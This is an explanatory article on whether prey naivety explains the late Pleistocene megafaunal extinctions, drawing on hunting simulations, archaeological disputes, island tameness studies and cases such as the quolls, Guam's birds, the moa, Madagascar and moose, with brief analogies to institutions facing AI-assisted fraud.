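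Two other assumptions make extinction more likely. The people never run short of food, because they switch to something else when this prey becomes scarce. And h never changes, so a hunter catches as many animals when 1,000 remain as when 100,000 do. In reality, hunters would have to search longer for rare animals. A fixed h also means that the simulated prey never learn to evade hunters in 514 years.

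### How much warier the prey would have had to become

The figures in this part are this reference's own calculations, using Surovell's equations, of how much learning would have saved the animals. Surovell does not address that question himself.

The prey replace their losses fastest at half their limit, because a full herd has no room to grow and a tiny herd has few mothers. With 50,000 animals, the herd can add 3,500 a year (50,000 × 0.14 × ½). But 10,000 people taking 0.75 animals each kill 7,500 a year. To survive alongside that many people, the animals would have to become wary enough to cut each person's catch below 0.35 a year, a fall of more than half.

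The table shows what happens if they don't.

| Years since people arrived | People | Prey killed that year | Prey remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1,700 | 1,250 | 91,000 |
| 414 | 3,800 | 2,900 | 75,000 |
| 448 | 4,700 | 3,500 | 65,000 |
| 500 | 6,000 | 4,500 | 34,000 |
| 514 | 6,300 | the last animals | 0 |

For most of those five centuries, the prey seem to be coping. A century before the end, about three quarters of them are still alive. After about 448 years, the catch exceeds 3,500, the most the herd can ever replace. Nearly two thirds of the herd remains at that point, but it is certain to die out unless something changes. If the human population grows by 3.5% a year, the catch passes 3,500 after about 129 years, and the prey die out 41 years later.

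Slower human growth postpones the extinction without preventing it. If the human population grows by half a percent a year, the catch takes about 890 years to pass 3,500. A low enough limit on human numbers can prevent the extinction. If the land could support only 4,000 people, about 69,000 prey would survive indefinitely, but with 5,000 people, the prey would eventually all die. So extra time helps the simulated prey only if they become harder to catch during it, or if something else keeps the number of hunters down.

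In the model, the herd can also recover late in its decline. Suppose that in year 500, with a third of the herd left, each person's catch suddenly fell from 0.75 animals a year to 0.3. About 6,000 people would then take 1,800 animals a year from a herd that could replace about 3,100, and the herd would recover. Twelve years later the same change would fail, because fewer than 10,000 animals would remain and they could replace fewer than 1,300 a year. Real animals couldn't all become wary overnight, so they would need to start earlier, when the population's decline would give little sign of how close the collapse was.

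These numbers describe an invented herd, and the exact years depend on the settings. The end is sudden partly because of the assumption that hunters catch rare prey as easily as common prey. But the herd survives only if losses fall below replacement before it becomes too small, whatever the numbers.

### Does extinction require naive prey?

An earlier simulation suggests that hunters could have caused the extinctions without being especially skilled. Alroy (2001) modelled people and 41 species of large plant-eaters in North America at the end of the ice age, and the model correctly predicted survival or extinction for 32 of them. He assumed that the human population grew slowly, and that people put limited effort into hunting and hunted at random instead of seeking out particular species. The model produced the extinctions without climate change.

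The extinctions need not have been sudden either. Alroy told UC Santa Barbara that they happened over about 1,000 years, so slowly that the hunters "didn't realize it until it was too late". Losses spread over that long may be too small in any one lifetime to attract attention, which matters for any society that hopes to notice a slow danger in time.

Brook and Bowman (2002), in *Explaining the Pleistocene megafaunal extinctions*, found that the results of such models depended heavily on how naive the modeller supposed the prey to be. Modellers who treat prey as equally easy to catch from the first encounter to the last are assuming that the prey don't learn. Brook and Bowman also argued that the dates from Australia were too imprecise to prove blitzkrieg there.

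These findings are compatible. Even partly wary prey can die out if hunters kill more than the survivors replace. Enough wariness would save them, but we can't learn from a model how wary the real animals were.

How much prey must reduce hunters' success to survive depends on how fast they breed. In Surovell's equations, a species whose population grows half as fast as his camel's can replace at most 1,750 animals a year instead of 3,500, so it would have to cut each hunter's success by more than three quarters rather than half. Large mammals generally breed slowly, so they would suffer most from hunting even if they were no more naive than small ones. The largest species died out most often, which is therefore good evidence for hunting but poor evidence for naivety.

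### Why prey can seem to disappear before people arrive

Nagaoka and colleagues mention studies in which many American species appear to have died out before people reached them. If they did, people can't have caused those extinctions. But Surovell found that overkill itself could create this appearance.

Archaeologists date people's arrival on a continent by the oldest site they have dated, and palaeontologists date an extinction by the youngest dated remains. Nobody is likely to find the first campsite or the last mammoth, so these methods put arrival too late and extinction too early. Both errors make the overlap between people and prey look shorter than it was.

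Estimates of when people arrived have larger errors than estimates of when their prey died out. People are rarest just after they arrive, so they leave few sites, and older sites have had longer to erode. Prey that die out through overkill remain fairly common until shortly before the end, so one of the last animals is much easier to find than one of the first human sites.

To measure the effect, Surovell drew 30 dates for people and 30 for prey from the simulated record and repeated this 1,000 times. The oldest human date was typically 486 years after people arrived, and the youngest prey date was 58 years before the prey died out. These errors total 544 years, but the true overlap was 514 years, so in a typical sample the prey would appear to have died out 30 years before people arrived. In an illustrative set of runs, the human and prey dates overlapped in only about 43% of cases.

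More dates mostly improve the estimate of when the animals went extinct. With 500 dates each for the animals and for humans, the error for extinction falls below 10 years, while the error for human arrival is still about 179 years.

This explanation can account for a gap of a few centuries at most. Surovell himself argues that a growing human population could hardly have gone undetected for thousands of years. The model also leaves out geography, and real species can last much longer in some regions than in others. In South America, some dated animals are more than 2,000 years younger than the peak in the record, and the giant deer *Megaloceros* seems to have lasted in Eurasia for more than 5,000 years after its own peak. Contamination with younger carbon may have made some of these dates too recent, but the giant deer may really have survived that long.

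### What the first Americans hunted

Direct evidence of hunting is scarce. Nagaoka and colleagues count between 15 and 26 North American sites, depending on how strict the criteria are, where stone tools were found with the remains of extinct large animals and can be linked to them. Those sites cover only five of the 37 lost genera: mammoths, mastodons, gomphotheres (another group of elephant relatives), camels and horses.

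Supporters of overkill reply that the killing was too quick to leave many buried remains. Nagaoka and colleagues object that this turns missing evidence into support for the hypothesis. They add that many mammoth remains have survived at sites without signs of people, so supporters would have to show that remains preserve less well at sites where people were present. In a survey of 91 archaeologists at a 2012 conference, 82% thought that the North American extinctions had several causes.

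New work has strengthened the evidence that early Americans ate very large animals. A team led by Ben Potter and James Chatters studied animal bones from 50 sites between Alaska and South America. According to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere* (July 2026), the team multiplied the number of animals at each site by the edible tissue each would provide. Between 83% and 88% of the food came from megaherbivores such as mammoths, gomphotheres and giant ground sloths.

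The researchers also compared the bones with the animals likely to have lived nearby. People who ate whatever was available would have eaten plenty of rabbits, but rabbits hardly appear among the bones, while mammoths, which were much rarer, dominate. The conclusion that people targeted large prey held even when the team deliberately inflated the counts of small animals. Popular Archaeology's *Early hunter-gatherers in the Americas likely targeted large prey such as mammoths* reports that the people had darts, throwing spears and butchering tools, but no tools suited to trapping small prey or processing plants.

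This diet may explain how people spread so quickly. Hunters who enter new country usually need generations to learn its plants and smaller animals, but hunters who know mammoths can follow them into the next region and use the same skills there. This would have been especially bad for the prey, because each population further south would have had no experience of human hunters when it met people already practised at hunting similar animals.

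The dates fit such a movement. Mammoths and horses disappeared from Alaska around 13,300 years ago. The megafauna hunted by Clovis people, who made a widespread early type of stone spear point, were gone from North America by 12,800 years ago. Gomphotheres and giant ground sloths lasted in South America until about 11,600 years ago. Potter calls this a strong circumstantial case that hunting was a major contributor to the extinctions, with climate change making them worse.

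Potter also says that the animals "would have had no learned wariness" of the newcomers. That is a reasonable guess about animals meeting humans for the first time, but counts of butchered bones can't test it, because the counts would be much the same if the mammoths had fled and the hunters had usually caught them.

In a study also published in 2026, Metin Eren and colleagues doubt that the Clovis evidence shows hunting at all. They argue that stone tools among mammoth bones could equally mean that people found a dead mammoth and cut it up. Eren reasons in Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters* that if archaeologists can't be sure people killed an elephant relative at any single Clovis site, they can't claim people killed too many.

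The two camps also disagree about the diet of one Clovis woman, whose infant was buried in Montana about 13,000 years ago. In 2024, researchers analysed chemical traces in the infant's bones and concluded that the mother had eaten mainly mammoth and other large animals, according to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Study reveals mammoth as key food source for ancient Americans*. The bones contained a lot of the heavy form of nitrogen, which accumulates in meat-eaters. Eren replies that people can't digest so much protein, and suggests that she may have eaten maggots, which can also be very high in heavy nitrogen, according to Archaeology's *Did Clovis People Hunt Large Animals?* (2026).

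Eren is right that butchery marks don't prove a kill, but uncertainty about each site isn't evidence that people only scavenged. Scavenging also wouldn't explain why large animals disappeared as humans arrived. Popular Archaeology's *Extinct South American megafauna were a staple in the diet* reports that Luciano Prates and colleagues found that extinct megafauna were a staple food in southern South America. This makes hunting more plausible and answers the common objection that people rarely ate these animals.

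### The missing kill sites in Australia

The Australian evidence is much weaker. In *Australia's First Peoples*, Archer, Akerman and colleagues (2025) review four claims that people killed or butchered a now-extinct animal in Australia, and reject or doubt all of them.

Archer had helped to make one of the claims himself in 1980, when he and two colleagues described a cut in the shin bone of an extinct kangaroo from Mammoth Cave in Western Australia as a possible sign of butchery. X-ray scans in the new study showed long cracks inside the bone, of the sort that form as a bone dries, and a short crosswise crack next to the cut that stopped where it met two of them. The short crack must therefore have formed after the long ones, and the blow that made the cut probably caused it too. So somebody cut the bone long after the animal died, perhaps while digging it out as a fossil.

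The other claims concern *Diprotodon*, a giant relative of the wombat, and *Genyornis*, a giant flightless bird. Another researcher has attributed marks on a *Diprotodon* tooth to tiger quolls, small meat-eating marsupials. A piece of *Diprotodon* limb bone from a rock shelter has no clear tool marks, and people may have carried it there as a curiosity. Researchers still disagree about whether the eggshells attributed to *Genyornis* came from that bird or a smaller one.

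Archer and colleagues find no hard evidence of hunting, but caution that "this is not to say that it did not happen". Svenning and colleagues note that the record is limited and contains no kill sites. A few people hunting 50,000 years ago might have left nothing that anyone could find today. Still, Australia is not a clear case of skilled hunters killing naive animals, because nobody has shown that people hunted these animals at all.

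### Could the climate have killed them?

Svenning and colleagues argue in detail that climate change did not cause the extinctions. If it did, the animals' inexperience with hunters would be irrelevant.

Their main argument, the one that troubled Martin, is that ice ages and warm periods had alternated many times before without selectively killing off large animals. Some of those earlier cycles had more ice or sharper cooling than the last one. North America had elephant relatives continuously for about 16 million years, through intense changes in climate, and then lost them all. Earlier climate shifts did cause extinctions, but in groups such as trees and molluscs. In the last 50,000 years, many species of large animals died out, but few species of small land animals or plants did.

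The geography of the extinctions also doesn't fit a climatic explanation. Losses were severe in California, southern Australia and the South American pampas, where the climate had been fairly stable. Most of the extinct species lived in temperate or tropical places, and many could eat a wide range of foods.

Researchers can track the decline of large plant-eaters more closely with the spores of fungi that grow on their dung. As the animals become scarce, fewer spores settle in layers of mud. At one Australian site, the spores fell about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much. In parts of North America, they fell between 14,000 and 13,000 years ago, before the sharp cold spell that some researchers blame for the decline. But the spores didn't always fall in stable conditions. At sites in Brazil and Peru, they fell during wetter periods.

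Tusks show that mastodons matured at younger ages during their last thousand years in North America. Animals that are short of food usually mature later, so these mastodons were probably eating well.

Other studies have reached different conclusions. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018) used the number of radiocarbon dates from different periods to estimate how human and animal populations in North America had changed. If people caused the extinctions, animals should have declined as human numbers rose. This happened in three cases, but five others fitted climate change better. *Climate change, not human population growth* found that megafauna declines across the continent matched changes in climate but not in human numbers.

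Both results deserve some weight, but they rely on tracing human numbers when people were hardest to detect. In Surovell's simulation, a small founding population leaves few sites even while its hunting begins to reduce the prey. Svenning and colleagues add that because the climate was always changing, a study of one region over a short period can easily find a climate shift that coincides with a decline in prey.

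Climate and hunting may also have caused the extinctions together, as Barnosky, Koch and colleagues (2004) conclude for the Northern Hemisphere in *Assessing the causes of late Pleistocene extinctions on continents*. In Surovell's equations, a change in climate that halved the number of animals the land could support would also halve the number the population could replace each year. A herd that had survived such a change before might not survive another while people were hunting it. This combination seems more plausible than climate alone, though Svenning and colleagues argue from the global pattern of extinctions that climate explains little.

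### Animals that had centuries or millennia to learn

Svenning and colleagues blame people for the extinctions but reject the blitzkrieg version of overkill. Animals disappeared quickly in many places, but across whole continents the extinctions took thousands of years. South American sites where people killed now-extinct megafauna span about 10,000 years. Svenning and colleagues think a long decline should be expected, because human populations kept growing and hunting technology kept improving.

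Many American mammal populations survived the first few centuries after skilled hunters arrived, then died out anyway. If animals had died out only because they met skilled hunters suddenly, these survivors should have become steadily safer. The American record is therefore less encouraging for gradual adaptation than the usual contrast with Africa suggests.

In South America, the delay may have ended when hunters changed their weapons. Prates and Perez (2021), in *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points*, found that megafauna lived alongside people for about 2,500 years before declining. The decline began when people started using Fishtail points, a new kind of stone spear point. The human population changed over the same period, so the weapon may not be the only cause. But if Prates and Perez are right, 2,500 years of living alongside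 people did not prepare these animals for the change in hunting.

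## Island animals that had no fear of predators

Researchers can only guess how wary the extinct animals of the continents were. On islands, they can measure the wariness of living animals that have had no predators for thousands of years, or for only a decade or two. According to *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness*, islands also account for an estimated 95% of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500, largely because island animals were so vulnerable to hunters and introduced predators.

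### Why wariness fades

A lizard that flees burns energy, stops eating and may lose a chance to mate. Fleeing is still worthwhile where predators are common, but without predators, calm lizards get more to eat and tend to leave more offspring, so natural selection gradually removes the nervousness. Learned wariness can disappear even faster, because young animals have no frightening encounters and no frightened elders to copy.

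A standard measure of wariness is flight initiation distance, or how close a threat can come before an animal flees. Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, gathered published measurements for 66 lizard species from five continents and many islands. They included only studies in which a researcher walked steadily towards the lizard at a known speed, and left out lizards that were used to people. Their analysis accounted for body size and approach speed, because large lizards flee sooner than small ones and lizards flee sooner from a fast approach than a slow one.

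Island lizards let people come closer than mainland lizards did, and lizards on islands further from the mainland let people come closer still. Among the 25 island species, remoteness, body size and approach speed together explained 65% of the variation. Island size made no clear difference.

Closely related lizard species were no more alike in their flight distances than the other factors would predict, which suggests that wariness depends more on where lizards live than on their ancestry. That makes it less likely that island lizards are tame because naturally calm families are better at settling remote islands. Cooper and colleagues had no direct evidence that a lack of predators caused the tameness, but other work supports that explanation. They cite a lizard population that became tamer within 30 years of being moved to an island with fewer predators. In the Balearic Islands, Cooper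 and Pérez-Mellado found that lizards fled sooner where predation was heavier.

Some island animals are warier than their mainland relatives. In *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards*, researchers chased lizards on seven islands and a nearby peninsula. On the islands, 58% escaped, compared with 14% on the peninsula. The subtitle suggests a possible reason, that people had acted as predators by collecting too many specimens.

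### Quolls that lost their fear in 13 generations

The northern quoll, a spotted, meat-eating marsupial about the size of a kitten, shows how quickly a population can lose its defences. Quolls on the Australian mainland were dying out because they ate cane toads, a poisonous introduced species. *Demographic evaluation of translocating the threatened northern quoll to two Australian islands* describes how conservationists moved 64 quolls to two toad-free islands in 2003. Three years later, one island had about 3,600 females.

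The islands also had no dingoes or cats. Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018), in *The perils of paradise*, compared island quolls with quolls from the mainland, where both predators were common. They tested wild-caught animals and their captive-born offspring. Yirka (2018), in *Species found to lose fear of predators after 13 generations*, reports that the quolls had to put their snouts through holes in a box to reach food, and that some of the holes were lined with dingo or cat fur. Mainland quolls and their captive-born young avoided the predators' smell. Island quolls, after only 13 generations apart from these predators, showed no sign of recognising it.

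The captive-born mainland quolls had grown up away from dingoes, so they probably inherited their aversion to them. Amboseli elephants, by contrast, must learn to tell Maasai voices from Kamba ones. Quolls had lived with dingoes for thousands of years, but the island population lost its aversion in little more than a decade. Chance may have contributed to the loss, since the whole island population descended from a few dozen animals.

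The loss mattered when people tried to return the quolls to the mainland. Jolly, Kelly and colleagues (2018, *Out of the frying pan*) released 29 island quolls in Kakadu National Park, where dingoes killed many of those trained to avoid toads. All 29 had also received basic training to avoid predators, but it did little good.

Jolly, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *Training fails to elicit behavioral change in a marsupial*, then tried a stronger method, showing captive-born island quolls a live dingo or dog while giving them electric shocks through the cage floor. Afterwards the quolls were no better at avoiding the smell of dingoes. The shocks, kept mild for ethical reasons, may have been a poor substitute for an attack. Or quolls that have lost the inherited ability to recognise a predator may find it very hard to learn it.

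### Does keeping some predators preserve the defences?

The biologist Daniel Blumstein proposed the multipredator hypothesis, which holds that prey can keep their defences against a missing predator as long as other predators remain. Carthey and Blumstein (2018) explain the reasoning in *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World*. An animal that avoids foxes but ignores eagles will probably die young, so selection favours animals that inherit both defences together. If the foxes then disappear, predation by eagles still favours animals with both defences.

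The main evidence comes from tammar wallabies, small relatives of kangaroos. They kept the ability to recognise mammalian predators on islands that had only other kinds of predators, but quickly lost it on islands with no predators. *What Need for Speed?* (2025) found a similar pattern in the sprint speeds of lizards from different islands. Lizards from islands with predatory mammals were fastest, those from islands with only other kinds of predators were in between, and those from islands with no predators were slowest.

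Defences can last a very long time. California ground squirrels can still recognise rattlesnakes after more than 70,000 years apart from them, according to *Overcoming the phantoms of the past*. Other predators may have kept the squirrels alert, or the ability to recognise a rattlesnake may be so small a burden that natural selection has not removed it.

However, a population may keep some of these defences and lose others. Frank, Carthey and Banks (2016), in *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?*, mention captive tammar wallabies from a population that had lived without mammalian predators for 9,500 years. The wallabies tried to escape from stuffed foxes but did not react to the smell of foxes. A wallaby like that might escape a fox it sees in the open but walk into one hiding in a bush.

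Blumstein's hypothesis is also about predators that the prey's ancestors knew, so it doesn't imply any protection against a new one. Carthey and Blumstein think prey may recognise a new predator if it resembles a familiar one or has some general mark of a predator, such as large forward-facing eyes or the smell of digested meat. If the same holds for institutions facing AI, experience with ordinary fraud would help most when AI-assisted fraud still looks like fraud.

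### Three ways to be naive

In 2007, Peter Banks and Chris Dickman divided prey naivety into three levels. As Frank and colleagues describe them, the levels differ in the stage at which the prey's defence fails.

At level one, prey do not recognise the danger. The native lizard of Menorca is a likely example. In *From tameness to wariness*, lizards from three of its populations reacted no differently to the scent of predatory snakes than to no scent. The species had already disappeared from Menorca's main island after people introduced new predators. Failing to recognise a predator's scent isn't always fatal, however. Another lizard, itself introduced to Menorca, also ignored the snakes' scent, and it still lives alongside them across the island.

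At level two, prey recognise the danger but respond in the wrong way. The kakapo, a flightless New Zealand parrot, tends to freeze when alarmed. This can hide the green bird from an eagle, which hunts by sight, but does little against a cat or stoat following its scent. Kakapo also nest on the ground, and their loud mating calls are easy to locate. Carthey and Blumstein count them among the New Zealand birds that introduced mammals have nearly wiped out.

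At level three, prey respond sensibly but the predator still catches them. When golden eagles settled on islands off California, the small foxes there soon changed when they were active. Their numbers kept falling, according to *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control*. A researcher who measured only the foxes' behaviour would have concluded that they were adapting.

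Some researchers add a fourth problem, in which prey overreact. *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* gives the example of an animal that hides for so long that it eats too little.

### How long naivety lasts

Banks and Dickman suggested that prey that survive the first impact of a new predator tend to move up through these levels. Bandicoots, small digging marsupials, seemed to offer a way to see how long this takes. Dingoes reached mainland Australia about 4,000 years ago, while pet dogs and cats came with Europeans about 200 years ago.

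Carthey and Banks (2012), in *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?*, asked people in Sydney about the holes that bandicoots dig in lawns at night, and analysed answers about 197 backyards. Yards with dogs had fewer fresh holes than yards without pets, but cats made no difference. Most of the dogs slept indoors, so they probably weren't simply chasing the bandicoots away. Carthey and Banks concluded that thousands of years with dingoes had taught bandicoots to avoid dogs, but that 200 years with cats had not been long enough for them to learn to avoid cats.

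Tasmania provided a test because dingoes never reached it. Frank and colleagues surveyed 548 people in and around Hobart and found, as they had predicted, that bandicoots visited yards with dogs as often as yards without them. But the Hobart and Sydney surveys measured different things. The Hobart survey asked about sightings and droppings and left out holes, which residents might have confused with those of other animals. In Sydney, holes had shown a link with dogs but sightings had not. The Tasmanian bandicoots may be more naive, but the surveys can't establish that.

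*Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators* (Anton, Geraldi and colleagues, 2020) combined 40 studies of how prey respond to introduced predators. Prey were most naive when they had no native predator closely related to the new one. Their naivety declined with the number of generations since the predator arrived, and on average they needed about 200 generations to start defending themselves.

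Two hundred generations could pass in about two centuries for an animal that breeds at one year old, but would take 5,000 years for elephants, whose generations last roughly 25 years. The figure is also an average over very different animals. Anton and colleagues found that prey in the sea and in fresh water were naive overall, while prey on land were not, so 200 generations is a poor guide to how long a large land mammal would need.

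A later analysis, *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (Wallach, Ramp and colleagues, 2022), found no such delay. It combined 134 experiments on 36 species of small mammal, each comparing how wild animals behaved near a predator's scent and near a harmless one. The predators were medium-sized mammals such as cats and foxes, some native and some introduced within the last 200 years. The animals were equally wary of native and introduced predators. On average, a predator's scent changed their behaviour by 0.6 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. Their wariness didn't depend on how many years or generations they had lived with an introduced predator.

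The two analyses disagree partly because they cover different animals. Anton and colleagues included fish and other water animals, and some prey that had never met the predator. Wallach and colleagues studied only small mammals already living with the predator. Wallach and colleagues conclude that prey that survive first contact usually become wary within a few generations, or even a few years.

That conclusion leaves out the prey that did not survive. Australia lost several small mammals after cats and foxes arrived, and nobody can now test whether those species were more naive than the rest. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that naivety may have contributed to past extinctions, and that most of the species in their experiments are not threatened. Here too, filtering out the extinct species makes adaptation look faster than it was. Reacting to a scent is also only the start of a defence,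 as the California foxes show.

### Guam's birds and the brown tree snake

On Guam, an island in the western Pacific, most forest birds had no chance to become wary. The brown tree snake arrived soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. The island had no native tree snakes, so its birds had no experience of a predator that climbs at night to their nests and roosts. By the usual count, ten of Guam's twelve native forest bird species had disappeared from the wild there by the late 1980s. The birds vanished first in the south, where the snake had spread first, and last in the north.

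Forty years was a long time for birds that can breed every year, but a snake that finds a nest usually eats the eggs or chicks, so no young bird survives to learn from the encounter. The snakes also ate lizards, which were plentiful, so snakes remained numerous after birds became rare. Surovell's simulated hunters could also switch to other food.

The few birds that survived in the wild had nests that were hard for snakes to reach. Swiftlets nested on cave walls, and starlings survived mainly around buildings on an air base. Two other species, the Guam rail and the Guam kingfisher, survived because people protected them, as did the southern white rhino. Biologists caught some of the last birds of both species and bred them in captivity.

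### The moa of New Zealand

Moa were giant flightless birds, the largest weighing more than 200 kilograms. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand in about the late 13th century, and all nine species of moa were probably extinct by the middle of the 15th, about 150 years, or five or six human generations, later. New Zealand probably had only a few thousand people at the time.

Haast's eagle, the largest eagle known, hunted moa before people arrived. If having one predator keeps prey alert to predators in general, moa should have had some wariness of people. But an animal that watches the sky may be poorly prepared for hunters on foot, and dogs and fire added to the danger.

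No one recorded how moa behaved when they first saw people, so their naivety is inferred from the behaviour of other island birds. Moa may have died out even if they were not very naive. Svenning and colleagues note that the birds lost from islands were disproportionately large and flightless, and large birds tend to breed slowly. Moa took years to mature. Even if a generation lasted only five years, 150 years would have allowed 30 generations, far short of the 200 in the estimate by Anton and colleagues.

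### Madagascar's long overlap

Until about 1,000 years ago, Madagascar had giant lemurs, giant tortoises, hippos and elephant birds, which were huge and flightless like the moa. These animals seem to have lived beside people for thousands of years before their numbers collapsed. If so, they had the long exposure to people that is supposed to have saved Africa's mammals.

The dates are in dispute. Godfrey, Klukkert and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar*, review the main estimates:

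| Event | Years ago | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People arrive | More than 10,000 | Cut marks on animal bones |
| | More than 4,000 | Stone tools in a northern rock shelter |
| | Little more than 1,000 | Critics reject the older traces |
| Farming and herding villages appear | About 1,300 | Pottery, iron tools and food remains |
| Large animals collapse | About 1,250 to 1,050 | Share of extinct species among dated bones |
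| Large animals die out | About 1,200 to 700 | Statistical estimate from the last dated bones |

Critics of an early arrival argue that the oldest cut marks are natural or were made by careless excavators, and point out that charcoal from the rock shelter gives different dates from the tools. Godfrey and colleagues reply that the dates for the tools are in the right order from bottom to top, while the charcoal has probably moved. A careful recent excavation also found hippo bones with chop marks very like the disputed ones, and new dates put some of the disputed bones at about 3,500 years old. This is good evidence that people were hunting or butchering hippos long before the collapse, though it doesn't show that people lived on the island continuously.

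The date of the collapse is less certain than the table suggests. An earlier study put it in the first half of the first millennium CE, when dung-fungus spores became scarcer in lake mud. Bones show that at least nine now-extinct species or groups survived well beyond the main period of extinction, into the second millennium CE, and people reported seeing hippos as late as the 20th century.

Godfrey and colleagues argue that the animals died out because people took up farming and herding. The early inhabitants hunted, fished and gathered, and were too few to do much damage. Then trade across the Indian Ocean brought rice, cattle, goats and dogs. Farming fed a much larger population, and people burned forest to make room for fields and herds.

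Hunting increased too. Herders have less reason than people who live by hunting to avoid wiping out their prey, because they can live without wild meat. Butchered bones from before about 1,200 years ago are rare and scattered. After that, they turn up in large numbers at sites near water, where animals would have gathered to drink. By about 800 years ago, the bones at these sites come only from species that still exist.

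A stalagmite in a north-western cave supports this account. Its carbon reflects the plants growing above the cave, and its oxygen reflects the rainfall. Between 1,100 and 1,000 years ago, the carbon changed sharply as grass replaced trees and shrubs, but the oxygen hardly changed. Drought therefore can't explain the loss of forest there, but fire and grazing can.

In the driest part of the island, large animals were declining during a long drought before farming spread. But the same species had survived droughts as bad or worse. Godfrey and colleagues think the drought weakened them and that farmers and herders then kept them from recovering.

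### What Madagascar does to the idea that exposure protects

If people arrived in Madagascar more than 4,000 years ago, its large animals had about 3,000 years of contact with humans and still died out. If people arrived little more than 1,000 years ago, the collapse followed quickly, as in New Zealand. The earlier date has better support, so Madagascar is probably a counterexample to the claim that long exposure is enough to save prey.

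One explanation is that the animals never adapted because early hunters put so little pressure on them. In Surovell's simulation, prey that never became harder to catch could still survive indefinitely if the land supported few enough people. Farming raises the number of people the land can support, so it could have put the animals at risk of extinction after thousands of years of living alongside people.

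The animals may instead have become wary of hunters but then faced a different kind of danger. Wariness can help a lemur avoid a man with a spear, but it doesn't help when the forest burns down, and it may do harm if fear of people keeps an animal away from the only water in a drought. No one knows how wary Madagascar's extinct animals were, so the evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

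Long coexistence with a threat does not show that prey have adapted to it. The threat may have been weak, as human hunting may have been in Africa if disease kept human numbers down. Similarly, if institutions get through several years of AI progress with little damage, they may have built good defences, or few people may yet have used AI in ways that would test them.

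## Moose and sperm whales that learned within a lifetime

Long contact with people did not save Madagascar's large animals, but some animals have learned to cope with a predator within a few years of meeting it. Moose did so when wolves returned to the Yellowstone region in the 1990s, and sperm whales probably did when whalers reached the North Pacific in the nineteenth century.

### Moose that had forgotten wolves

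Moose south of Yellowstone had lived without wolves and grizzly bears for at least 50 years, or 10 to 15 moose generations, when the predators returned. Berger, Swenson and Persson (2001), in *Recolonizing carnivores and naive prey*, compared moose there and in Scandinavia with moose in Alaska, where the predators had never left.

Researchers played recordings of wolf howls and coyote calls to moose and put out wolf and grizzly scents, using human urine as a comparison. They sometimes wore a moose costume to get close enough. According to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *Yellowstone Moose Have Lost Some Spring in Their Step* (2001), moose in predator-free areas were six times less likely than Alaskan moose to recognise these signs of danger. Alaskan moose often stopped feeding or took a defensive posture.

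At first, brown bears returning to Scandinavia killed naive adult moose at unusually high rates, and wolves around Yellowstone killed many moose calves, as Mongabay's *Fear and conservation* (2008) reports.

Mothers that lost calves near Jackson Hole, Wyoming, became five times more sensitive to wolf calls. Joel Berger, who led the study, thought that losing a single calf might make a Wyoming moose as wary as an Alaskan one. Mothers also pass their fear on to their young, according to Mongabay, so a calf can learn to fear wolves without narrowly escaping them itself.

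Moose can lose this wariness quickly too. People put moose on Kalgin Island in Alaska, which has no wolves or grizzlies. About 40 years later, after only eight to ten moose generations, Berger played them the calls of ravens, which follow wolves to scavenge from their kills. The calls put some other Alaskan moose on alert, but the Kalgin moose took little notice, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Moose ravens and memories sharp teeth*. Evidently, moose can still learn about wolves after a population has forgotten them. Northern quolls, by contrast, didn't regain their caution towards dingoes even with training.

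Berger and colleagues saw a rough parallel between the moose and the animals that first met human hunters between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, which were also naive. They argued that because the moose learned so quickly, conservationists need not fear that returning carnivores will wipe out local prey.

The parallel is weaker than it looks, because wolves and bears had hunted the ancestors of these moose for a very long time. Berger said that the moose already had "mechanisms for predator avoidance". American mammoths had no such history with people. Berger (2007), in *Carnivore repatriation and holarctic prey*, cautioned that findings about returning native predators may not apply to predators that are new to an area.

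### Scandinavian moose that did not relearn

Wolves returned to south-central Scandinavia in the early 1980s, after about a century's absence. In *Cross-continental differences in patterns of predation*, Sand, Wikenros and colleagues (2006) expected moose to become harder to kill with experience. They found no sign of this, even in territories that wolves had occupied for 21 years.

The researchers followed 3,400 kilometres of tracks in the snow to see how wolf hunts had ended. They compared the results with older studies from Alaska and from Isle Royale, an island national park in Lake Superior. Wikenros (2011), in *The Return of the Wolf*, gives these figures:

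| | Scandinavia | Alaska | Isle Royale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chased moose that wolves killed | 26% | 5–13% | 3–8% |
| Wolf hunts that ended in a kill | 43–61% | 19% | 13% |
| Moose that stood and faced the wolves | 6–8% | 56% | 32–40% |
| Moose that people shot each year | 25–40% | under 5% | none |

Moose behaviour probably explains the gap in wolf hunting success. Differences in pack size, body size, the age of the moose, snow depth and the time of year did not explain it. A moose that turns and faces wolves has a good chance of driving them off, but Scandinavian moose usually run. They rarely confront people either. When researchers in Scandinavia caught newborn calves by hand, the mothers defended them in only 2 of 131 captures, whereas teams in North America normally needed a helicopter to keep the mother away.

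Sand and colleagues blame human hunting, which became the main cause of death for Scandinavian moose once the wolves had gone. Many Scandinavian hunters use a dog that finds a moose and barks at it, holding it in place until the hunter arrives. Standing and facing the attacker is a moose's best defence against wolves, but it makes the moose easy for these hunters to shoot. Over several decades, hunters may have removed the moose most inclined to stand their ground.

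Moose may also learn to flee. Swedish hunters must shoot a calf before its mother, so a cow can survive a hunt in which she loses her calf. *Physiological and behavioural responses of moose to hunting with dogs* suggests that this experience teaches cows to flee. It also reports that none of the moose in its trials stood up to the dog or the person. These observations fit natural selection and learning equally well.

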